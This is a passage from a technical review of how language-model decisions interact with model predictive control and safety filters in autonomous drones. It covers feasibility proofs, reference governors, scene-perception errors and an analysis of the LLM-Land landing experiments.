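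Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address the related conflict between safety constraints and motor limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems with simple safe sets, they give tests that certify in advance a region where the filter's optimization always has a solution. Elsewhere, designers need a fallback in case the optimization fails, which is a good reason to combine the filter with a trusted backup.

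A filter can also disrupt MPC when both are working correctly. If MPC commands a speed of 5 metres per second and the filter reduces this to 3, the drone ends up somewhere the plan did not predict. The rest of the old plan no longer starts from the drone's position, so the shifting argument for recursive feasibility fails at that step. MPC may then command 5 again. Xue and Figueroa found that their filter could dominate the motion and make it abrupt when paired with conventional planners such as MPC.

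The usual remedy is to give MPC the same limits as the filter with a slightly larger margin, so that the filter acts only when something has gone wrong. The planner can also take the filter's corrections into account when it replans, as in later work by Figueroa's group. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) suggests that MPC and a filter can work together. In its tests, a small delivery robot completed all ten obstacle courses using MPC with either of two learned barrier filters, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. With only ten courses, that difference could easily be due to chance. On one course, the barrier value dipped slightly below zero, where the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot avoided a collision because the designers had added a physical buffer around each obstacle.

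## Do the controller's guarantees survive the language model's changes?

The standard proof that MPC will always find a valid plan applies to one fixed optimization problem. When a language model moves the goal or widens a no-go area, it creates a new problem, often while the drone is moving. The proof carries over only if the old plan, shifted forward by one step, is still valid under the new settings. Only some kinds of change always meet that condition, so the claim that MPC stays safe whatever the language model outputs has to be tested separately for each kind of change.

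### Cost weights

The least dangerous change is to the cost weights, because a plan's validity does not depend on its cost. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (2021) proves that, for linear systems with bounded disturbances, the state stays within its limits and the next optimization problem has a solution whatever cost parameter the learning component supplies.

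Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) seem to contradict this in their work on full-size cars, *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, where they warn that unsuitable weights can leave the controller without a solution. The likely explanation is a missing terminal set, a region where the car can safely remain and where the standard proof requires every plan to end. The 2021 proof imposes a similar requirement on the first predicted state instead. Some controllers have neither requirement, so their plans have to be valid only up to the horizon. Weights that reward speed can then bring the car to a bend too fast for any later plan to get it round. Two of the seven numbers that Zarrouki and colleagues tune are also penalties on soft constraints, so a poor choice can leave violations with too small a penalty.

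Their remedy is a catalogue of weight sets chosen in advance. An optimizer discards any set that breaks the car's acceleration limits or lets it stray too far sideways, and a learning program picks from the rest as the car drives. The car drove well even when the learning program was untrained. A language model could pick from the same catalogue, but the optimizer tested each set without switching between sets, so its tests do not show that every sequence of switches is safe.

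Weights can also undermine stability, the guarantee that the drone settles at its goal. The usual proof requires the terminal control law $\kappa_f$ to reduce the terminal cost by at least the stage cost at every step:

$$
\Phi\bigl(f(x,\kappa_f(x))\bigr)-\Phi(x)\le-\ell\bigl(x,\kappa_f(x)\bigr).
$$

If a language model raises the weights in $\ell$ without changing $\Phi$, this inequality can fail. In Lee's one-state example, the controller multiplies the state by $ar/(r+s)$ at each step, where $a$ is the system's natural growth factor, $r$ the penalty on the input and $s$ the penalty on the final state. With $a=1.5$ and $r=s=1$, the factor is 0.75 and the state shrinks. If a language model triples $r$ to make the motion gentler, the factor becomes 1.125 and the state grows. A drone with properly designed hard limits would stay inside them, but it might never settle over the pad.

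### Goals

A new goal usually moves the terminal set, where every plan must end. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023) point out in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* that this can leave the optimization problem without a solution and so void every guarantee about the controlled system.

Even a reasonable goal can leave the solver without a plan. *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (Krupa, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which position must stay between −10 and 10, speed may not exceed 2 and acceleration may not exceed 0.5. The controller plans five steps ahead. If every plan must end at rest exactly on the goal, the solver can find a plan for a vehicle at rest only when the goal is within 3 units. It finds none for a goal 4 units away, even though nothing is in the way.

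The remedy in their tutorial is to give the controller an intermediate goal of its own. Along with the plan, the solver chooses a resting state $x_a$, the input $u_a$ that holds it there and the corresponding output $y_a$, such as a position. It then minimizes

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i-x_a,\,u_i-u_a)+\Phi(x_N-x_a)+V(y_a-y_r),
$$

where $y_r$ is the goal that the language model requested. The first two terms steer the plan toward the intermediate goal, and $V$ pulls the intermediate goal toward the requested one. Since $y_r$ appears only in the cost, no request can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. The theorem is correspondingly strong: if the problem has a solution now, it has one at the next step for any value of $y_r$, including a point outside the permitted area. If the request then stays the same, the vehicle settles at the reachable resting point that $V$ scores as closest.

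For goals, control theory largely supports the first view. The basic theorem covers linear systems whose permitted states form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted states stays inside the region. A yard with a fence across it is not convex. Extensions cover nonlinear systems, but a drone could still stop on the wrong side of the fence because that is the nearest point to the goal.

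### A wider buffer at the wrong moment

Suppose the delivery drone is flying at 5 metres per second toward a parked vehicle 6 metres ahead and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$
\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}=\frac{5^2}{2\times4}=3.125\ \text{metres}.
$$

With a 1-metre buffer around the vehicle, the drone has 5 metres in which to stop and can do so with 1.875 metres to spare. The language model then detects someone in the driver's seat and widens the buffer to 5 metres, which leaves the drone only 1 metre. Even at full braking, it would cross the new boundary at about 4.1 metres per second.

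| Treatment of the 5-metre buffer | What the solver returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | No plan | Depends on how the software handles the failure |
| Soft, with a heavy penalty | Full braking | The drone stops 2.875 metres from the vehicle, 2.125 metres inside the buffer |
| Soft, with a light penalty | A compromise with the cost of delay | The drone may brake late or pass close to the vehicle |
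| Soft, with the 1-metre buffer kept hard | A plan that respects the 1-metre buffer | The penalty determines how much wider the clearance is |

The hard constraint can produce the worst outcome. If the software responds to the failure by repeating the last command, the drone keeps flying at 5 metres per second. After 0.575 seconds it is 3.125 metres from the vehicle and will hit it unless it has begun to brake by then. A request for more caution removed the protection of the original 1-metre buffer, which would have prevented this collision.

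Lee warns that neither holding the last command nor clipping a new one to fit the limits is a safe response in general. Better responses include continuing with the rest of the old plan if it has been verified, handing over to a backup controller, and making a controlled stop, although none of these is safe from every starting state.

The arrangement in the last row of the table seems best for a yard. The engineer's minimum clearance stays a hard constraint, and the language model's 5-metre clearance becomes a soft constraint outside it. The solver can then still find a plan, and the drone brakes as soon as the warning arrives if the penalty is heavy enough. However, the 5-metre clearance is no longer guaranteed.

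The language model's advice was reasonable. The drone could have followed it from 8.125 metres away, or from 6 metres at no more than 2.8 metres per second.

### Loosening is safer for the proof than tightening

Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, state the condition that the wider buffer violates. Their controller learns about some obstacles only as it goes. Let $g_{n|k}(x)\le0$ be the constraint for time $n$ as the controller understands it at time $k$. For the old plan to stay valid, every state $x$ in it must satisfy

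$$
g_{n|k+1}(x)\le g_{n|k}(x),
$$

so new information may relax the limits on the existing plan but never tighten them. If $D(x)$ is the drone's distance from the vehicle and $b$ the width of the buffer, then $g=b-D(x)$. Widening the buffer from 1 metre to 5 raises $g$ by 4 everywhere.

Other proofs use similar conditions. In *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024), on robots among moving agents, each updated set of permitted states contains the previous one. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) requires that the set of possible model parameters never grow.

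LLM-Land allows the language model only to remove free space, but removing space can leave the controller without a plan. The opposite rule, which allows the model only to add free space, preserves the proof, but a mistake by the model can then remove real protection.

A designer could combine the two rules. The drone would start with a 5-metre buffer around every vehicle, the language model could reduce it for vehicles it judges harmless, and a fixed limit would keep the buffer from going below 1 metre. Each reduction leaves the old plan valid, so only restoring a wider buffer needs a further check.

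Batkovic and colleagues take a related approach. Their controller starts with a cautious estimate of what unknown obstacles might do, so that later measurements can only narrow it. Every plan must also lead to a known safe set, where all constraints will hold, including those the controller has not yet discovered. They note that engineers often assume a machine at rest is in such a set. This assumption suits a parked car better than a drone hovering where a thrown ball could hit it.

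### Forecasts and average cost

A forecast changes the motion that the controller predicts but not the limits. Suppose a language model forecasts a headwind that will slow the drone by an extra 1 metre per second squared. The controller then expects the drone to stop from 5 metres per second in 2.5 metres, so it may delay braking until the buffer is that close. If the wind never comes, the drone needs 3.125 metres to stop and goes 0.625 metres into the buffer. Replanning cannot prevent this, because the drone is already braking as hard as it can.

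The proof of recursive feasibility normally assumes that such errors do not occur. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026), which applies the method to disease spread, assumes that its forecast of transmission is exactly right over the whole horizon. It notes that updating the forecast can make the problem infeasible at later steps, and it restores the guarantee with a version of the method that allows for bounded errors. *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) mixes a learned forecast with a nominal one and proves that the problem still has a solution even if the controller changes the mixture at every step. That proof requires a set of permitted states such that, from any state in the set, some available input keeps the system in the set.

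A designer could use the language model's wind forecast in the objective function and the worst credible wind in the constraints. A bad forecast would then waste energy without reducing the distance reserved for the drone to brake.

InstructMPC, which turns text into forecasts, comes with a theorem about cost. Wu and colleagues measure regret, the difference between what the system actually paid and what it would have paid with the best fixed setting of its predictor, chosen in hindsight. Over $T$ steps, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log T}$:

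$$
J(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T)-\min_{\theta}J(\theta)\ \le\ C\sqrt{T\log T}.
$$

Here $J$ is the total cost, $\theta_t$ is the predictor's setting at step $t$ and $C$ is a constant. After each step, the system adjusts the predictor to reduce the forecast errors that matter most for control. It learns the true disturbances only $k$ steps later, where $k$ is the length of the forecast, and this delay adds a term proportional to $\sqrt{kT}$ to the bound. Ignoring everything beyond $k$ steps adds a second term, proportional to $T\rho^k$ with $\rho<1$. Lengthening the forecast in proportion to $\log T$ keeps the second term from growing and gives the stated bound. The average extra cost per step therefore falls toward zero as $T$ grows.

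The theorem assumes that the forecasts are a linear function of the parameters being tuned, plus a constant, which is only approximately true for a whole language model. In a later version for power grids, Wu and colleagues tune a small network that turns the encoded text into forecasts, which makes the assumption easier to meet.

Neither version of the theorem covers limits on the state or the input, and a low average cost would not show that the drone had respected them. If the cost is the squared distance from the path in metres and the regret is exactly $\sqrt T$, the regret over 10,000 steps is 100, an average of 0.01 per step. A single step spent 10 metres off course also has a cost of 100, so the bound allows a nearly perfect flight with one deviation that could cause a collision.

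### Switching between manoeuvres

Switching rapidly between two manoeuvres can be unstable even if each is stable on its own. A language model might send a drone to the left of a shed, switch to the right a second later, then switch back. The drone could hover in front of the shed or swing from side to side more and more widely.

Control theorists usually deal with this by limiting how often switches occur. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) defines an average dwell time $\tau_a$ by requiring the number of switches between times $s$ and $t$ to satisfy

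$$
N(s,t)\le N_0+\frac{t-s}{\tau_a}.
$$

With $N_0=2$ and $\tau_a=5$ seconds, for example, the drone may switch at most six times in 20 seconds. The usual proof assigns each mode a measure of how far the system is from its target. While a mode is active, its measure shrinks at rate $\lambda$, and a switch can multiply the measure by at most $\mu$. The system settles if $\tau_a>\ln\mu/\lambda$. If a switch can at most double the measure and $\lambda$ is 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed about 1.4 seconds.

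*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example of a system that is stable if every switch comes at least a certain time after the last, but not if that time is only the average gap. An engineer who has shown that a drone stays stable when decisions are at least 2 seconds apart therefore can't assume it will stay stable when they average 2 seconds apart, since some may come in bursts. Using a timer to enforce the minimum gap is safer than relying on the average.

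These results cover switched systems in general, not MPC specifically, and they assume that every mode has the same target. A drone that switches sides of the shed on its way to the same pad fits that assumption, but one diverted from the pad to the lawn does not. The results also concern whether the system settles, so the controller must still check that the new manoeuvre has a valid plan from the drone's current state. Du and Chan describe stability under switches triggered by a language model as largely unanalysed.

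### Accepting only changes that leave a plan

A simple check handles changes to goals, constraints and manoeuvres. Before adopting a decision from the language model, the software does the following:

1. It predicts the drone's state at the moment when the change would take effect.
2. It solves the optimization problem from that state with the proposed settings.
3. If the solver finds a plan that obeys every hard limit and ends in the terminal set, the software adopts the new settings together with that plan.
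4. If not, it keeps the old settings and continues with the old plan.

The shifting argument then covers the whole flight, so the controller always has a workable plan, whatever the language model proposes. An accepted change comes with a plan that solves the new problem. After a refused change, the old plan, shifted forward by one step, still solves the old problem.

The argument holds only if the usual assumptions about the model of motion are true and the old limits remain achievable. If the parked vehicle starts moving toward the drone, the old plan may fail too, so the software needs a fallback such as the reserved recovery sets in AESOP. On a nonlinear problem, the solver may also miss a plan that exists, but this leads only to an unnecessary refusal. A more serious error is that the solver can report success when its plan is unusable, so Lee advises checking the returned plan against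 the limits and the equations of motion.

However, refusing the wider buffer outright would be a poor response, because the drone would continue at 5 metres per second toward a vehicle that the language model had just flagged, and might not brake until the 1-metre buffer forced it to.

A reference governor handles this better. It is a small program that sits in front of a controller and moves the setting it receives as far toward the requested value as safety allows. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) gives the rule as

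$$
v_n=v_{n-1}+\kappa_n\,(r_n-v_{n-1}),\qquad 0\le\kappa_n\le1,
$$

where $r_n$ is the request, $v_n$ is the value the governor passes on, and $\kappa_n$ is the largest fraction for which the system would stay within its limits if $v_n$ never changed again. The constraints hold at every step because $\kappa_n=0$, which keeps the previous value, is always a safe choice. *Feasibility Governor for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) applies the idea to MPC by adjusting the goal so that the terminal set stays within reach.

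Those proofs concern goals under fixed constraints, but the same reasoning extends to the buffer while the vehicle stays parked. The governor would accept

$$
b=1+\kappa\,(5-1)\quad\text{with}\quad \kappa=\frac{1.875}{4}\approx0.47,
$$

which gives a buffer of 2.875 metres. The drone would have to brake fully at once and would stop at that distance. This is the same motion that the heavily penalized soft constraint produced, except that the clearance is now a hard limit. Once the drone has stopped at the boundary, the governor can't widen the buffer any further until the drone moves back, so the designer also needs a cost that rewards retreating.

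A governor can fail if the language model changes several things at once. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) notes that the classical argument relies on the previous value remaining admissible. A new wind forecast could make the old goal unsafe, and then keeping it ($\kappa_n=0$) offers no protection.

### Treating the language model's errors as a disturbance

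Checking for a valid plan protects the drone from impossible requests, but not from possible ones that are slightly wrong. To analyse those, Du and Chan write the language model's decision as the ideal decision plus an error $\delta$. Their proposed template for the analysis combines three conditions.

The error must rarely be large, so that $P(\lVert\delta\rVert>\varepsilon)\le p(\varepsilon)$ for some known function $p$. A small error in the decision must cause only a small change in the command, $\lVert\Delta u\rVert\le L\lVert\delta\rVert$. And the machine under its fast controller must be input-to-state stable, which means that

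$$
\lVert x(t)\rVert\le\beta\bigl(\lVert x(0)\rVert,t\bigr)+\gamma\Bigl(\sup_{\tau\le t}\lVert d(\tau)\rVert\Bigr).
$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from the intended state and $d$ is a disturbance. The first term bounds the effect of the starting error, which fades with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been none. For example, if a system governed by $\dot x=-x+d$ starts 4 metres off its path and the disturbance never exceeds 0.1, its deviation is at most $4e^{-t}+0.1$ metres after $t$ seconds.

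If all three conditions hold, the language model's error acts as one more disturbance, and the drone should stay within a distance that grows with the size of the error and the time between calls. Du and Chan also match the language model's other faults to problems familiar from networked control, where a controller and a machine communicate over an imperfect network.

| Fault in the language model | Equivalent in networked control | Existing method of analysis |
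|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delayed signal | Stability tests that take the delay into account |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost message, so the last value stays in force | Random models of message loss |
| Output in discrete fragments of text | Signal rounded to fixed levels | Analysis of rounding error |
| Plausible but false answer | Corrupted measurement | Input-to-state stability |
| Calls at irregular intervals | Sampling triggered by events | Event-triggered control |

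The first three comparisons are useful. A delay affects the controller in the same way whether a radio link or a language model causes it, and engineers can measure how often calls fail. The fourth comparison is much harder to justify.

A small error can make the MPC problem unsolvable. In the buffer example, the problem has a solution with a hard buffer of 2.87 metres but none with 2.88 metres. Around that point, no constant $L$ relates the size of the error to the change in the command, because there is no command at 2.88 metres. The second condition can therefore fail where the drone has the least room for error, unless a soft constraint or a governor keeps the problem solvable.

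A probability bound on each answer also gives less assurance as the number of calls grows. If 1% of answers have an error above $\varepsilon$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 100 calls is 63%. Even when the state stays within the predicted distance, the drone is safe only if that distance is smaller than its clearance from the nearest obstacle.

The largest gap is the lack of a bound on the language model's error. Du and Chan describe false answers as bounded disturbances in their abstract, but concede in their discussion of open problems that the error "is not yet a bounded disturbance". A language model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities do not reveal its error rate. Du and Chan call finding a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and report that none of the methods they reviewed provides the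 uniform bound that the template requires. They call it a template and not a theorem because each method they survey applies it under its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of calls.

Published accuracy rates are not enough to estimate $p(\varepsilon)$, because they show how often a language model is wrong but not by how much. To estimate it for the buffer, researchers could have experts choose a suitable width for each of many scenes and measure how far the model's choices differ from theirs. If none of 3,000 independent scenes produced an error above $\varepsilon$, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of such errors was below about one in 1,000. The result would apply only to similar scenes, and the experts would first have to agree on the ideal width.

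### Certificates that state a probability

Some researchers set aside the language model's error and calculate the chance that the machine itself will stay safe. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, do this for a simulated car on a slippery road. Let $\Psi_k$ be the probability, calculated at step $k$, that the car will stay within a permitted distance of the lane's centre for a set number of future steps. The user chooses a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$. With the time step taken as one unit, the controller may use only inputs for which

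$$
\mathbb E[\Psi_{k+1}]-\Psi_k\ \ge\ -a\,\bigl(\Psi_k-(1-\varepsilon)\bigr),\qquad 0\le a\le1.
$$

This works like a barrier function in a safety filter, except that the margin is a probability instead of a distance. If the required probability is 0.90, the current one is 0.98 and $a=0.5$, the expected probability may fall to 0.94 at the next step and 0.92 at the one after. Wang and colleagues prove that if $\Psi$ starts above $1-\varepsilon$ and the controller satisfies the condition at every step, the expected value of $\Psi$ never falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

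Before each run, the language model turns the user's instructions into a safe set, an initial estimate of the road's grip and rules for updating that estimate. A separate fast loop does the driving, so the car is never given a new limit halfway through a manoeuvre.

In 30 simulations on ice, two other MPC-based controllers failed to keep the lane when they planned ten steps ahead, but not when they planned 20. With the certificate, the safety probability stayed above the required 0.90 at every horizon tested. Wang and colleagues also gave three language models a user's mistaken report that the icy road was dry. The models' initial friction estimates averaged 0.82 to 0.90. Measurements during the run brought them down to about 0.35, close to the true value, and the car stayed safe in 94 to 100% of first runs. This is encouraging because the correction came from tyre measurements and did not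 depend on the language model detecting the user's mistake.

The theorem would not apply to the drone in the buffer example. At a distance of 6 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second, the drone has zero probability of staying outside a 5-metre buffer, so the starting condition fails. A system that accepted new limits in mid-flight would need the same kind of check as before, and could adopt a new safe set only if $\Psi$ exceeded $1-\varepsilon$ under that set.

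The guarantee is also an average. An expected probability of 0.90 could mean that every run is 90% safe, or that nine runs in ten are certain to succeed and the tenth is certain to fail. The guarantee covers only a limited number of future steps from each moment, not the whole journey. A drone over a yard would need a far smaller risk, and calculating very small risks requires an accurate model of rare events. If the language model writes the wrong safe set, the guarantee is still valid for that set, but the system may be unsafe.

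Du and Chan see more promise in applying conformal prediction to the language model's choices, so that the model defers when it is too uncertain. That method limits how often a planner picks a wrong option, while the certificate of Wang and colleagues limits how often the machine leaves its safe set. A drone needs both, because it can fly safely to the wrong lawn, or crash even when the planner has chosen the right one.

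### What would settle the dispute

To test the claim that MPC stays safe whatever the language model outputs, an engineer can replace the language model with a program that can send any decision the interface allows. These decisions include extreme weights, unreachable goals, false forecasts of wind, and buffers that widen just as the drone runs out of room. The program should search for the most damaging sequence of decisions, since random ones could easily miss it. A single violation of a hard limit would refute the claim for that design. For simple systems, a proof covering every permitted decision would be better.

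The most informative trial would compare three versions of the same controller: one that adopts every change, one that rejects any change without a valid plan, and one with a governor. Researchers would record how often the solver had no plan, how close the drone came to each obstacle, and how many well-founded warnings each version rejected or weakened. The last measure is needed because a controller that ignored the language model would score perfectly on the other two.

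On the present evidence, the controller's guarantees survive changes to the cost if the hard limits and the terminal set stay fixed, and changes of goal if the controller sets its own intermediate goals. They do not survive unchecked changes to constraints and forecasts. A trial of this kind could show whether checks and governors preserve the guarantees in practice, but not whether 5 metres was the right buffer for that vehicle, because that depends on what the language model knew about the scene.

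## Is the description of the scene accurate enough?

The controller and the language model usually work from different descriptions of the same scene. The controller needs positions in metres many times a second, while the language model needs something it can relate to general knowledge, such as the word "toddler". An error in either description can bring the drone too close to someone even when every limit in the optimization problem still holds. For example, a 5-metre buffer doesn't protect a person if the controller puts it in the wrong part of the yard, or if the description given to the language model leaves that person out.

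### Four ways to describe a yard

Suppose a child is 4 metres from the landing pad and walking toward it. Software can pass this to a language model in four main ways.

| Input | What it might contain | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | "A child is playing in a backyard" | Position, speed, the number of people, any measure of doubt |
| Detector with free-text labels | "Child", a box in the image and a score | Distance, direction of travel, anything not on the word list |
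| Map of tracked objects | Child, 4.0 m from the pad, approaching at 1 m/s | Posture and context, anything undetected, often the error in each number |
| The image itself | Everything the camera recorded | Reliable distances, and motion if there is only one frame |

A caption can be entirely true and still omit a child who is in the scene. In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models caption 500 street images. Of GPT-4o's sentences, 99.6% were correct. Its precision was 100% but its recall was only 78%, which suggests that omissions were a bigger problem than inventions. Newer models probably omit less, but even a complete caption doesn't give the coordinates of the objects it describes.

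AESOP's alarm relies on an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever objects an engineer names and so can search for a paddling pool without retraining. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five such detectors on 3,592 overhead images. The best found 24.7% of the objects, and more than two-thirds of its detections were false. Another, Grounding DINO, found 218 of 86,558 objects when it searched for all 80 categories at once, and 2,650 when it searched only for categories present in the image. A word list long enough to cover every hazard may therefore make each hazard harder to find. Some of the images came from satellites, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a drone 10 metres above a lawn.

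People are hard to detect from above because they may cover only a few pixels of an image. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, report that a standard small detector found 54.5% of the people in search-drone images. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a review of a decade of aerial perception research, concludes that accuracy depends largely on altitude, viewing angle and object size, and that larger models help little. A drone therefore gets its worst description of the yard when it is high up, which is also when it has the most time to change its plan.

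A map in metres suits the controller best, but software has to compute the metres from pixels. In Yaqoot, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *UAV-VLRR*, a vision-language model marks targets and obstacles on an overhead image, and MPC flies between them. The software finds the width of ground in view from the camera's height $h$ and field of view $\theta$:

$$
W=2h\tan(\theta/2).
$$

Motion-capture cameras showed that the five obstacles were 13 to 22 centimetres from where the system estimated them to be. Of the 24 coordinates for targets and obstacles, 21 were too close to the origin, usually by 5 to 13% for those more than a metre from it. This looks like a scale error, which would grow with distance in a real yard. The formula also assumes that everything lies flat on the ground. Seen from 10 metres up, the head of a 1.7-metre-tall person standing 4 metres to one side lines up with ground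 4.8 metres to that side.

Giving the image directly to a vision-language model preserves posture and context, but current models are poor at estimating distances. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested 23 models on questions about real indoor scenes, and 20 of them tended to underestimate distances. Even with the most informative views supplied, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 25% of the true distance only 84% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol 89%. Underestimates can be unsafe because they place the child closer to the camera than they really are, which leaves their far side less protected.

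A model's answer also doesn't necessarily show how uncertain the model is. In 37% of its runs, Opus noted that it had never seen an object but still answered a question about it. The scoring gave no credit for declining an answerable question, so guessing made sense in that test. A controller that receives only the final number can't distinguish such a guess from a measurement.

Separate tools can measure the scene for the model. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, gave a small vision-language model a three-dimensional object detector, a depth estimator and ordinary geometry code. Its score for absolute distances rose from 0.46 to 0.74 out of 1. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, divide the work similarly for simulated emergency landings. Software finds flat surfaces, a vision-language model ranks pictures of them, and a laser scanner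 converts the chosen picture into a position. The drone ended up an average of 0.8 metres from its target in one scene and 1.1 metres in the other.

Better measurement does not ensure correct judgment, because a model can apparently recognize a hazard and still call the scene safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 60 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The models correctly answered questions about what was visible for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged safety for only 15 to 28.

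### From a camera image to two fields

LLM-Land, the drone-landing system from May 2025, gives its language model the sparsest of these inputs. Cai and colleagues process each scene as follows:

1. The drone takes the latest frame from its forward-facing camera and shrinks it to 384 by 384 pixels.
2. BLIP, a model that describes images, turns the frame into a short caption.
3. A search by meaning and by keyword finds the three most relevant passages in an onboard safety knowledge base. The knowledge base classifies obstacles as static or moving and as human or inanimate, and gives minimum safe altitudes and buffers.
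4. A small language model reads the result and outputs two fields. One is "yes" or "no" for whether the obstacle is dynamic, and the other is a minimum altitude in metres.
5. The planner uses these fields to set an altitude floor and an unsafe region. It discards paths that cross the region, and MPC plans in the space that remains.

Neither field gives the obstacle's position. "Yes" and "3 metres" cannot define a region in space without it, so it must come from another source, such as the depth camera. Cai and colleagues list the language model's lack of precise geometric reasoning as one of the system's limitations. The format also provides only one verdict for the whole scene, even if the yard contains both a parked car and a child.

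### What the landing tests measured

In the main test, the drone started 2 metres above the landing zone and off to one side, while a simulated person moved unpredictably nearby. A landing succeeded if the drone touched down within 0.5 metres of the target without hitting the person or coming within 1 metre of them. By this definition, the 50-trial success rates given earlier were 34% for plain MPC, which used depth data alone, 6% with a language model added, and 96% with both a language model and retrieval.

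A second experiment repeated the open-field test and added two other simulated settings.

| Method | Open field | Urban | Forest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| MPC with a language model | 8% | 12% | 6% |
| MPC with a language model and retrieval | 94% | 74% | 80% |

Each success rate comes from 50 trials, so the 74% in the urban setting is compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 84%. The gaps between methods are far too large to be chance. However, a drone that lands 0.6 metres from the target counts as the same failure as one that hits the person, so the success rate alone cannot show how much danger each method created.

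The language models also differed from one another.

| Language model | Average latency (seconds) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.45 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.51 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 1.89 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.25 | 60% |

Latency here is the time from the arrival of sensor data to the publication of the language model's result. The paper's text gives 1.01 to 1.27 seconds for the two Qwen models, which contradicts its table. Cai and colleagues attribute the largest Llama model's poor result to delay, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the slower Qwen model did better than the faster one. Cai and colleagues also observed that the Qwen models made more formatting errors than Llama.

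The only physical evidence is a demonstration in a motion-capture room, where a life-sized manikin sat on a chair beside the drone's route. The system classified the manikin as a dynamic obstacle, and the drone climbed over it and landed. The manikin did not move, and the captioning and reasoning ran on a laptop on the ground, connected by Wi-Fi. The flight shows that the parts can work together, but not that the drone could respond to a child running across the yard.

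### Why a language model first made landings worse

Cai and colleagues blame incoherent output for the drop from 34% to 6%. Such output could have disrupted the controller in several ways. If the language model labels the same person dynamic in one frame and static in the next, the unsafe region appears and disappears, and the planner keeps changing course. An unnecessarily large region can leave MPC without a valid plan, as in the earlier example of a buffer that widened too late. An answer in the wrong format may give the controller no decision.

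Retrieval makes the task much easier because the language model only has to copy what an engineer wrote instead of working out how dangerous a pedestrian is. The printed prompt instructs the model to ignore free text and extract exactly two fields from the retrieved passage, where they are already labelled "Classification" and "Minimum Altitude".

The 96% may therefore come more from the knowledge base than from the language model's reasoning. A much simpler program could recognize the word "person" in the caption and read the same two values from a table. LLM-Land's experiments do not include a comparison with such a program, so they cannot show that the drone needs a language model for ordinary obstacles. A language model should be most useful for something missing from the table, such as a child under a blanket.

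The successor system from October 2026 also leaves this question open. Cai and colleagues had its language model assess each type of object once and stored the answers. In 20 simulated urban flights, every object was a person, car or truck with a stored answer, so the system never queried the language model. They left a comparison with a fixed table to future work. Their paper also repeats the landing percentages from 2025, including the 96%, but names a different language model, so those figures are not an independent replication.

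### Adding positions to the labels

The 2026 system does fix the missing geometry. It marks which pixels belong to a person, then combines them with the depth image to find the person's centre:

$$
P=\frac1{|M|}\sum_{(u,v)\in M} Z_{u,v}\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}.
$$

Here $M$ is the set of marked pixels, $K^{-1}$ converts the pixel at $(u,v)$ into a direction from the camera, and $Z_{u,v}$ is the depth in that direction. The planner puts a box around $P$ and takes the box's size from the stored answer. If the person disappears behind a parked car, the box stays in place for 3 seconds.

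In the urban flights, collisions fell to 0.45 per run, from 1.35 with a purely geometric planner. No other safety measure showed a statistically significant improvement. Average flight distance rose from 54.5 to 68.7 metres, and the motion became much jerkier. The planner in these flights was not MPC. A rate of 0.45 collisions in a flight of less than two minutes is also far too high for a real street.

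The camera software shrinks images to 224 pixels, which makes distant pedestrians hard to detect. Each bounding box has a centre and a size but no margin of error, so the planner treats the position of a distant, blurred figure as exact.

### How a controller can obey every limit and hit a child

Suppose the delivery drone is 3 metres above the pad, descending at 1 metre per second. A child 1 metre tall stands 2 metres from the pad, half hidden by a garden table, and starts walking toward it at 1 metre per second. In a system that learns about people only through captions, the error spreads as follows:

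1. *Caption.* BLIP describes a backyard with a table and chairs. Every word is true.
2. *Retrieval.* The search returns passages about furniture, which the knowledge base lists as static.
3. *Decision.* The language model answers "no" for dynamic and 0 metres for the minimum altitude. Both answers are right for a table.
4. *Constraint.* The controller must keep 3 metres from every person on its list. The list is empty, so every plan satisfies this requirement.
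5. *Motion.* The solver finds a smooth descent within all limits on speed and thrust. After 2 seconds, the drone is 1 metre above the pad, and the child's head is there too.

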